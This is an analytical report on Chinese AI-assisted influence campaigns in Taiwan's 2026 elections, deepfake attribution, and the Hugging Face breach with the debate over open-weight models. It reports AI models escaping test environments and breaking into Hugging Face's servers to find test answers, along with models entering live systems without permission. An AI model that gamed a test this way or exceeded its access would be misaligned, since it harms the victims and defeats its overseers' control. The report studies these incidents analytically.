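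Shen was also the target of the most widely shared deepfake, a 23-second clip in which a dazed man who looked like him breathed out white smoke. The Taiwanese fact-checking group Fact Link found that someone had replaced the face in a Chinese internet user's video, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026). Face-swapping software finds the face in each frame, generates a new one with the same position and expression, and blends the edges. The rest of the picture stays almost unchanged, so Fact Link could match the background to the original. A university specialist in detecting AI images confirmed that AI had generated part of the clip. Shen denied the drug claim and took legal action.

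The evidence for the network's Chinese origin varies in strength. Some accounts had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company, but 洪's summary describes the company mainly through an earlier accusation by Taiwan's National Security Bureau, so this evidence partly depends on the Bureau being right. Many accounts that claimed to be Taiwanese used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not normally used in Taiwan. Most of those accounts also showed a location in mainland China or Hong Kong. The locations are probably the best public evidence, because someone posing as Taiwanese has no reason to fake a mainland location.

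The investigators also noted that the accounts posted mostly during office hours. That suggests paid staff, but it doesn't show that they worked in China. Taipei and Beijing are in the same time zone, so a Taiwanese marketing firm would keep the same hours.

### Personas with a long warm-up

Vanderbilt University researchers, who had earlier published the GoLaxy files, worked with Doublethink Lab to look for fake personas. They used a tool that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to distinguish human users from automated accounts. They found traditional, hybrid and AI-powered activity, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises the New York Times report on the research.

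Some of the accounts attacked the DPP directly as corrupt or incompetent. Others posed as DPP supporters but spread Beijing's messages by interacting with pro-China accounts. The researchers called one type "cyberborgs" because a human operator wrote the posts and AI supplied the pictures. Some of these accounts also posted on an office-hours schedule.

Some accounts spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then introduced politics on Threads, Meta's text-based network, as the vote approached. Others began with food, animals and celebrities. Fortune-telling was another opening subject, according to the headline of 徐 (2026), *先聊算命再帶風向！Threads近2700可疑帳號遭通報 介選手法曝*. Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reports that an expert warned in June of a coordinated Facebook campaign that looked like a Chinese test run for the November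 elections. In *Tackling doubt and distrust*, Chew (2026) cites the political scientist Chen Fang-yu, who described hobby and sports pages that appear about six months before an election and later slip in political posts.

This slow method addresses the problem GoLaxy admitted in its files, that convincing accounts are hard to make. AI-generated pictures can keep an account active for months at little cost, but its operator still has to evade the platform's moderators for that long. The researchers found no evidence of the narrowly targeted messages GoLaxy had described.

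Language analysis is better at finding suspicious groups than at judging single accounts. Suppose 2% of 10,000 accounts are automated, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both automated and human accounts. It would catch 190 of the 200 automated accounts but also flag 490 of the 9,800 human ones, so nearly three quarters of its hits would be wrong. These numbers are illustrative, not Vanderbilt's. Checking whether flagged accounts also share timing, contacts and subjects can remove many of those errors. Language analysis is also less reliable now that ordinary people ask chatbots to polish their posts.

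A machine-like style also doesn't show who runs an account. In *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, the Times article in Portuguese, Barnes (2026) describes the accounts only as "believed" to be controlled by groups aligned with the Chinese government, a weaker claim than saying the government ran them.

Platforms can often see better evidence of an operation's origin than outside researchers can. In March, Meta described a network from China that had used internet connections in Taiwan to look local. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) reports that the network had spent $15,000 on advertisements and paid in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. The network seems to have relied on manual coordination, so not every Chinese operation needs AI. Before the election, Meta also removed nearly 2,700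 accounts that Taiwan's government had reported to it.

### The National Security Bureau's count

Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October that China had spread more than 2.5 million items of "disputed or false" information in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48% from 1.69 million a year earlier. This is the largest number in public debate, but it comes from a party to the conflict, since the bureau's job includes countering Chinese pressure. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the figures but no counting method.

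The total averages more than 9,000 items a day. It doesn't measure audience size, since a comment that nobody read counts as much as a video with a million views. "Disputed" is also a loose category, because a harsh opinion about energy policy can be disputed without being false. Better detection could explain part of the rise, as with TeamT5's count of hacking attacks.

According to the Bureau, official Chinese media often start a story, and "online troll armies" and public relations firms then spread it on Facebook, Threads, YouTube and forums. The Bureau listed AI-generated videos among the methods and said that China used AI to gather polling data and candidates' policies. It did not say how many of the 2.5 million items involved AI. It also reported that cyberattacks on government agencies surged over the summer, reaching 185.6 million in July, and wrote that it could not rule out preparation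 for election interference.

China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters. Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation.

Taiwan's police were more cautious than the Bureau about attributing election disinformation to China. The police agency's deputy head, Kuo Shih-chieh, said its origin was hard to determine because people hide their location with VPNs, Chew reported. By 16 November police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them further, with 193 Taiwanese suspects. Police can identify suspects at home more easily than abroad, so these cases probably overstate the domestic share, but Taiwanese people do make some election fakes. One film poster showed the KMT's Taipei mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating his rivals, and his campaign reported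 it to the police.

Some of the influence doesn't involve fakes. A Reuters investigation with the Taiwanese research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly amplified real Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and KMT politicians.

### What Seedance and Kling can do

Seedance, from ByteDance, and Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou, are two of the best-known Chinese video generators. Both run on their developers' servers. Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, can combine a written request with images, video clips and sound recordings to produce up to 15 seconds of video with matching sound. A user can supply a face in one file, a camera movement in another and a voice in a third. Soon after the launch, a realistic Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt drew complaints from Hollywood. ByteDance also suspended a feature that could produce a person's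 voice from a photograph of their face.

Kling 3.0, from the same month, makes clips of similar length with sound and can divide them into several shots. Kling also has a tool that copies the movements in one video onto the person in a photograph, which would be a convenient way to fake a video of a former president dancing.

These abilities are not evidence that anyone used Seedance or Kling to make the Taiwanese videos. Alibaba's Wan2.2-Animate, whose weights are public, can also copy movements or replace a person in existing footage. A simpler face-swapping program, of a kind that has existed for years, would have been enough for the Shen clip. Radio Free Asia describes an altered video from the 2024 presidential campaign in which Lai seemed to praise two rivals he had criticised in the original.

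### Can investigators identify the generator?

Investigators can often prove that a video is fake without learning which program made it. Fact Link did this by finding the source footage. To identify the program, investigators need a mark that its developer added or a trace that the program left by accident.

A visible logo is the easiest mark to read but also the easiest to fake, because anyone can paste in the logo of a competing generator. Some marks don't identify the generator. The word "noxparable" on the Taiwanese videos, for example, links them to a set of accounts.

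Metadata and hidden watermarks can directly identify the service that generated a video if they survive the upload. Watermarks are harder to forge than metadata, but usually only the developer or its partners have the software to read them. An investigator in Taipei would probably need ByteDance's help to find a Seedance watermark.

Accidental traces can come from the decoder, the network that turns a generator's compressed output into pixels. Each decoder tends to leave slight regularities in texture and colour that a person can't see. Researchers can train a classifier on thousands of clips from known generators to tell the generators apart. The classifier works best on original files from generators it was trained on. Clips that have passed through several platforms lose much of the fine detail it depends on.

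A simple classifier also has to assign every clip to one of the generators it was trained on. If researchers train it on Seedance, Kling and Wan, it may assign a clip from a fourth generator to whichever of the three is most similar. A better classifier can label the clip "unknown", but that doesn't identify the tool. Combining tools makes identification harder. Someone might create a scene in one program, swap a face in a second and sharpen the result in a third, and the last program could hide the traces left by the others.

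Wan's public weights also limit attribution. People who retrain a Wan model often leave its decoder unchanged, so traces in a video might still point to the Wan family, but they would not reveal who ran the model. Even identifying Kling with certainty would only narrow the search to its many users, in China and elsewhere. Kuaishou's account records could narrow it further, but outsiders can't inspect them.

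Taiwan's election law addresses the easier question of whether a clip is fake. Since 2023, candidates have been able to request a police forensic examination, and if the police confirm a deepfake, platforms must remove it within two days of the candidate's demand. A clip can reach most of its audience before the police finish examining it. Lin (2026) writes in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in more than three years.

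### What OpenAI found on its own service

OpenAI can connect some Chinese operations to a specific model because the operators used ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Its February 2026 report described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which involved stirring up anger over American tariffs on Japanese goods. The user later asked for help with reports on covert operations. These reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI found online posts that matched parts of the plan.

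Jao groups this case with "ChatGPT-assisted campaigns", including one on US policy debates described in OpenAI's June 2026 report. "Assisted" overstates ChatGPT's role in the Takaichi case, at least in the planning. But the case includes a statement of the operator's aims, written before the posts appeared, which the Taiwanese investigations lack. OpenAI could see it because a hosted model receives the whole request, including the goal, the target and any details the operator would never publish.

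Users sometimes reveal a lot about themselves through their requests to an AI model. In a Chinese operation that OpenAI reported in 2025, the people who generated social media comments also asked ChatGPT to write a performance review describing their work. An investigator who saw only the comments would have had to guess what organisation was behind them.

If the same operator runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or Qwen, outsiders see only the finished posts. As with hacking, published cases therefore probably overstate the share of the work done with American models. The Takaichi case shows how an operation can move to where an AI company can't see it. The user had other tools available after the refusal, and OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back.

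Direct evidence about the other tools is scarce. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which repeats a New York Times report, says that Iran and China used open-source AI systems to automate fake accounts and engagement. "Open-source" could refer to the language model or only to the agent software around it. These readings have quite different implications for the developers of Chinese models.

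Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, and his team found an AI prompt in a post on a Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces articles. The prompt was for a version of up to 500 words in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers. The site removed it within two minutes, but the edit history preserved it. The prompt is good evidence that someone used AI to write for Taiwan, but it doesn't show which model they used, because it would work in almost any of them.

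### Views and votes

On 4 December, six days after the election, Doublethink Lab reported that suspected China-linked Threads accounts had published thousands of posts, most of them critical of the DPP. Posts from 100 of the accounts drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That averages more than 250,000 views per account, far more than the typical account in earlier Chinese networks, which was abandoned or ignored.

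Chinese operators seem to have become better at reaching people since 2024. Before that year's presidential election, a large network known as Spamouflage used AI-generated news presenters to promote a "secret history" of Tsai. It had "practically no engagement from organic users", according to an analysis that Jao quotes. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* judged that the campaigns the institute had observed probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the results, and credited Taiwan's civil society and, in part, the government's public warnings.

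But the 25 million views could have come from far fewer people. One million frequent users who each saw 25 of the posts would produce the same total. A view may mean only that someone scrolled past a post, and many viewers probably disliked the DPP already. The experiment with covert arguments about basic income found that people can encounter political messages for weeks and hardly change their opinions.

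None of this rules out an effect on a close race. If one voter in 200 switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by a percentage point, but an ordinary survey could not detect that. To find a half-point difference in support between people who saw the videos and people who didn't, researchers would need more than 150,000 people in each group by the usual standards. They would also have to separate the effect of the videos from the reasons people watched them, since someone who follows anti-DPP accounts would be unlikely to vote for Shen anyway.

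The three investigations counted material, accounts and views, but did not measure the campaigns' effect on votes. An election result on its own can't show whether the campaigns worked, because the DPP could lose a city over housing costs or win one despite a smear that reduced its vote.

### Distrust and distraction

Many researchers think influence operations should not be judged by whether they change votes. Kuo said that much of the false material from overseas was not directly connected to the election and was meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Experts Chew interviewed described fake support for a candidate as part of the same problem. In October, posters celebrating a "wave" of enthusiasm for Shen appeared on Facebook fan pages, and a rival party's councillor suggested that paid trolls were behind them. Whether or not he was right, his suggestion gave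 voters a new reason to doubt that any enthusiasm they saw online was real.

Deepfakes can add to this through the "liar's dividend", which Jao describes as the ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because fakes are now easy to make. After the Shen video, a politician of any party caught on camera taking a bribe could more plausibly claim the footage was AI-generated.

The argument is plausible, but most of the support for it concerns what the operators want. Showing that the campaigns reduce trust would require repeated surveys of trust in elections, media and government. Ideally, these would compare people with different exposure to the campaigns, because trust also falls for ordinary reasons, such as a food safety scandal. Official warnings may also reduce trust. In November, Taiwan's election commission ran advertisements telling voters to watch out for AI fakes, which could protect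 people from the Shen video but make them more suspicious of genuine footage.

Distraction is easier to measure than persuasion. A Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, and Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked them from social media into Google searches. A search shows that a story made someone curious, even if that person later rejects it. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses the idea that such operations try to change what people talk about more than what they believe.

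The same method could work in Taiwan. Researchers could check whether searches linking Shen with drugs rose after the clip appeared, and whether he then had to talk about it in interviews instead of discussing Taipei's policies. A rise in searches would be evidence that the fake had taken up voters' attention, and researchers would not need to guess how anyone voted.

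## The Hugging Face breach and the dispute over open release

TeamT5 found that hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has weak safeguards. For similar reasons, defenders at Hugging Face, the American model-sharing company, used another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in July 2026 to work out what an intruder had done in their network. People on both sides of the argument over open release have drawn lessons from the case, some of which go further than it supports.

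### What GLM-5.2 did

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model when the two models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

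Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The team then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take one person over 140 hours at 30 seconds per event. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

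The team first tried leading hosted models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The log contained many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the guardrails "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where no provider could block the work and the credentials in the log stayed inside the company.

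The model's Chinese origin was probably incidental. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could download, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI had also found that the model never refused to build exploits when the request did not state a malicious purpose. This is a weakness in its safeguards, but it makes the model more useful to investigators whose material looks like an attack.

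Hugging Face says it removed the intruder by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, while GLM-5.2 analysed the log. Some accounts exaggerate the model's role. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), for example, calls it the company's "unlikely rescuer". Hugging Face has not published an error rate for the model's analysis or a comparison with another open model.

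The investigation also didn't identify the attacker, and on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified the model as its own five days later. If the attacker had been a criminal running an open model privately, Hugging Face might never have found out which model was used.

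### Arguments for open weights

The case best supports the privacy argument for open release. A breach log can contain working passwords and customers' files, so sending it to an AI provider gives one more company a copy to protect. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to share such material. Running a downloaded model locally avoids both problems, whether its developer is American or Chinese.

Refusals are a weaker argument for open release, because closed providers can partly prevent them by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Earlier membership might have prevented the refusals, but the credentials would still have left Hugging Face's systems. Vetting also lets a provider, or its government, decide who counts as a defender, as the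 US order on Anthropic's Mythos showed.

Open models can also be cheap, as the UK institute's figures for GLM-5.2 showed, but organisations that already own suitable servers save the most. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small firm could analyse a similar attack with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. No published test seems to answer that question, though for most companies the answer matters more than what GLM-5.2 can do in a data centre.

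An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model even if a hosted provider suspends its account, runs out of capacity or retires the model. This independence matters most during an emergency. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, Moonshot also says that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

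Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to choose and vet a capable self-hosted model before an incident happens. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Arguments against them

Z.ai cannot take back the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded. If someone discovers next year that the model is much better at cyberattacks than CAISI's tests suggested, those copies will still be on thousands of machines, and their owners can remove the model's remaining refusals. In 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign on its own servers and banned the accounts, but nobody can do that to people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

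On 23 July, two members of the US House of Representatives cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to have a technical way to throttle their AI systems. This requirement would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because their developers could throttle only the copies they host themselves.

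The arguments for and against open release rest on the same technical facts. The privacy that protected Hugging Face's credentials would also hide a hacker's work, and no licence can limit it to defenders. Vetted access to a closed model can favour defenders, because a hospital can prove who it is, while a criminal has to lie or buy a stolen account. The case for open weights therefore depends largely on how many legitimate defenders vetting would leave out, and it remains strong if a scheme serves 500 large companies well and ignores everyone else.

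The effect of any single release also depends on what people could already download. Without GLM-5.2, both Hugging Face and an attacker could have tried DeepSeek V4 Pro or an older GLM model. Reading a log is probably less demanding than attacking a network of 20 machines, so an older model might have read Hugging Face's log nearly as well. In that case, the newest abilities would help attackers more than they would help this kind of defence. Hugging Face could test how well the older models do by running them on the same log.

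### Does one success change the balance?

The case proves that an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. It doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. A rough way to think about the balance is

yearly damage = number of attacks × share that succeed × average damage per breach.

Hugging Face's experience bears mostly on the last term, the cost of each breach, because a faster investigation leaves an intruder less time to use stolen passwords. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each breach costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If an open model doubled the number of attacks and helped half the victims halve their losses, there would be 40 breaches at an average of $750,000, or $30 million in total. Twenty victims could truthfully report that the model had helped them, even though total losses had risen.

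If the model also helped companies fix their software, so that only 1% of attacks succeeded, the total would fall to $15 million. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why prevention can matter more than investigation.

The evidence on prevention is mixed. Xinhua's *新闻分析｜AI对网络安全的“双刃剑”效应日益凸显* (2026), an analysis from China's state news agency, cites a Financial Times report that recent Apple updates contained about five times as many security fixes as earlier ones. Apple credited AI tools with helping to find several of the flaws. But it also limited how many reports researchers could submit, because it was receiving so many reports of flaws that AI had made up. An Italian start-up used AI to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's laptop operating system in three weeks, but the limit kept it from submitting its reports.

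Models that speed up only the search for flaws will help attackers more than defenders, at least until repairs catch up. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders have to confirm it, write a fix and get people to install it.

Proving software correct could give defenders a more lasting advantage. In October, Anthropic and Theorem Labs reported that Claude had written about 180 million lines of machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project found and fixed hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived trillions of tests, according to *网络攻击愈发猖獗，防御方能否用AI扳回一城？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. A proof can rule out a type of error for every input, while a test checks only one input at a time. Because Claude is a closed model, the result supports using AI in defence but does not strengthen the case for open weights.

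Experiments that include both attackers and defenders would provide better evidence on open weights. Researchers could give incident response teams the same log and randomly assign them GLM-5.2, a closed model with vetted access, or no AI, then measure how long each team took and how many stolen credentials it missed. On a cyber range with human defenders, they could give both sides an open model and see whether intruders got further than when neither side had one. Public accounts of real incidents now come mostly from cases where attackers left a server exposed or defenders chose to write a blog post. Investigators could fill this gap by recording which models attackers and defenders used in every incident, including those where neither used any.

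### Two views of where the danger lies

Wei, a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television, argues that closed models are not inherently safer and that good governance now matters more than having the most powerful model. Xinhua's analysis provides more evidence for this view. After the breach, OpenAI found that other products it had made had escaped isolation. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations without permission.

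Those facts come from the American companies themselves, so Xinhua's politics are no reason to doubt them. They show that keeping weights private does not prevent accidents in the developer's own laboratory, but not that Chinese models behave better. In August, Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, and since Chinese developers publish few safety results, outsiders might not hear of similar accidents in their laboratories.

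CNAS accepts that some dangers come with any capable AI system that lacks adequate safeguards. But it mainly argues that the most significant dangers come from the party-state, which can use Chinese models itself or gain leverage as foreigners come to depend on them. CNAS thinks this dependence is dangerous "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

The Hugging Face case fits that argument poorly. Z.ai received no data, and Beijing could not have switched the model off. Hugging Face depends on China only for the next version, which a developer can withhold, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A harder problem is that training may have given the model biases that remain when it is run privately. A model that tended to overlook traces of Chinese state hackers, for instance, would be a bad choice for investigating their intrusions. There is no public evidence that GLM-5.2 does this, but a defender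 who expects such hackers would be wise to check its findings with another model.

The two views lead to different policies. If the danger comes from the Chinese state, governments should limit where people use Chinese models. If it comes from the models' capabilities, the same concern applies to an American company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

| Measure | Who acts | Status | Effect on weights already public |
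|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | US government | In force | Agencies must remove them |
| Risk assessment within 72 hours | US Commerce Department | CNAS proposal | Warns users |
| Export controls | Chinese ministries | Proposed in October 2026, with interim registration | None |
| Staged release | Developers | Some do it voluntarily | None |
| Testing before release | Developers and evaluators | Uneven practice | None |

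### The American ban on DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered most civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services built on its models. The order dates from late July but became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *US Orders Ban On Chinese AI Technology Deepseek From Federal IT Systems* that the order also bars agencies from buying from DeepSeek or its affiliates.

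The department warned that DeepSeek's products might send data to China or contain malware or vulnerabilities. It did not specify the threats behind the decision, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which relays a BBC report. DeepSeek's own app could send data to China, but weights on a disconnected computer could not. Malware or vulnerabilities could be present in both.

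Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, pointed out that the ban doesn't cover private companies or personal use, and that agencies will struggle to find every product that contains a DeepSeek model. A supplier may have built its chatbot on DeepSeek without telling anyone. The order also covers only DeepSeek, so it would not by itself stop an agency from using GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a separate ban on the DeepSeek application in intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research.

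### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. It also required exporters to register before selling, licensing or transferring a listed technology abroad, and to state who will receive it and for what use. The registration rule took effect immediately and lasts until the final list comes into force.

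The ministries proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and to restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the listed technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could reach non-state groups. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that other entries cover models trained on sensitive national data, and agents used in defence and core government work.

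The draft restricts open release much less than those headline bans suggest. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The controls would therefore not reach GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that people could already download GLM-5.3 when the draft appeared. The draft also excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export.

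Much depends on whether a general-purpose model that can write exploits counts as a listed technology. Its developer could still publish it under an automatic licence if officials treated it as a restricted tool for finding vulnerabilities, but no licence would be available if they treated it as a banned malware generator. The first approvals suggest that officials are taking a relaxed view. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). After the registration rule began, Moonshot also announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and its plan to publish the weights. It had removed hacking data from the training, but didn't say it did so because of the draft.

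The controls would thus do more to keep specialised Chinese hacking tools in China than to slow the spread of general models. Foreign defenders would also lose some of those tools, which they could use to find vulnerabilities and then fix them.

### Testing, and time to act on it

CNAS makes six proposals, none of which would ban a Chinese model. It wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release of an advanced Chinese system. It also proposes alerts from the US cybersecurity agency, together with a centre for sharing information about AI threats; security testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers; a classified testing programme; monthly meetings with allies; and a twice-yearly report on China's AI industry.

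To report within three days of a release, CAISI would have to work much faster. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on the 22nd day after the model's release and published the results nine days later, on 17 July. By then, Hugging Face had already used the model in an emergency. Three days is probably enough for short automated tests and a check of refusals, but not for repeated attacks on simulated networks or for learning how to get the best from an unfamiliar model. A quick initial report followed by a fuller one would be more realistic. Both approaches could only provide a warning, because testing would start after the weights were released.

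Staged release lets evaluators start testing a model before its weights are public. The developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later. In between, it can watch for misuse and still decide not to publish. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot allowed up to about a week and a half between the two steps. If evaluators met CNAS's 72-hour target on the hosted version, their first results would arrive before the weights were published.

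The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, though the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited their tests. They found that K3 could take over weakly defended networks, but Moonshot still released the weights.

Testing before release can prevent harm only if the developer decides in advance which result would stop the release. Moonshot's standard for open weights loosens as competitors' models improve, so a fixed rule would be stricter. If Moonshot had promised not to publish any model that can take over a company network with basic protections, and had tested K3.1 Pro for that ability first, it would probably have kept the model's weights private.
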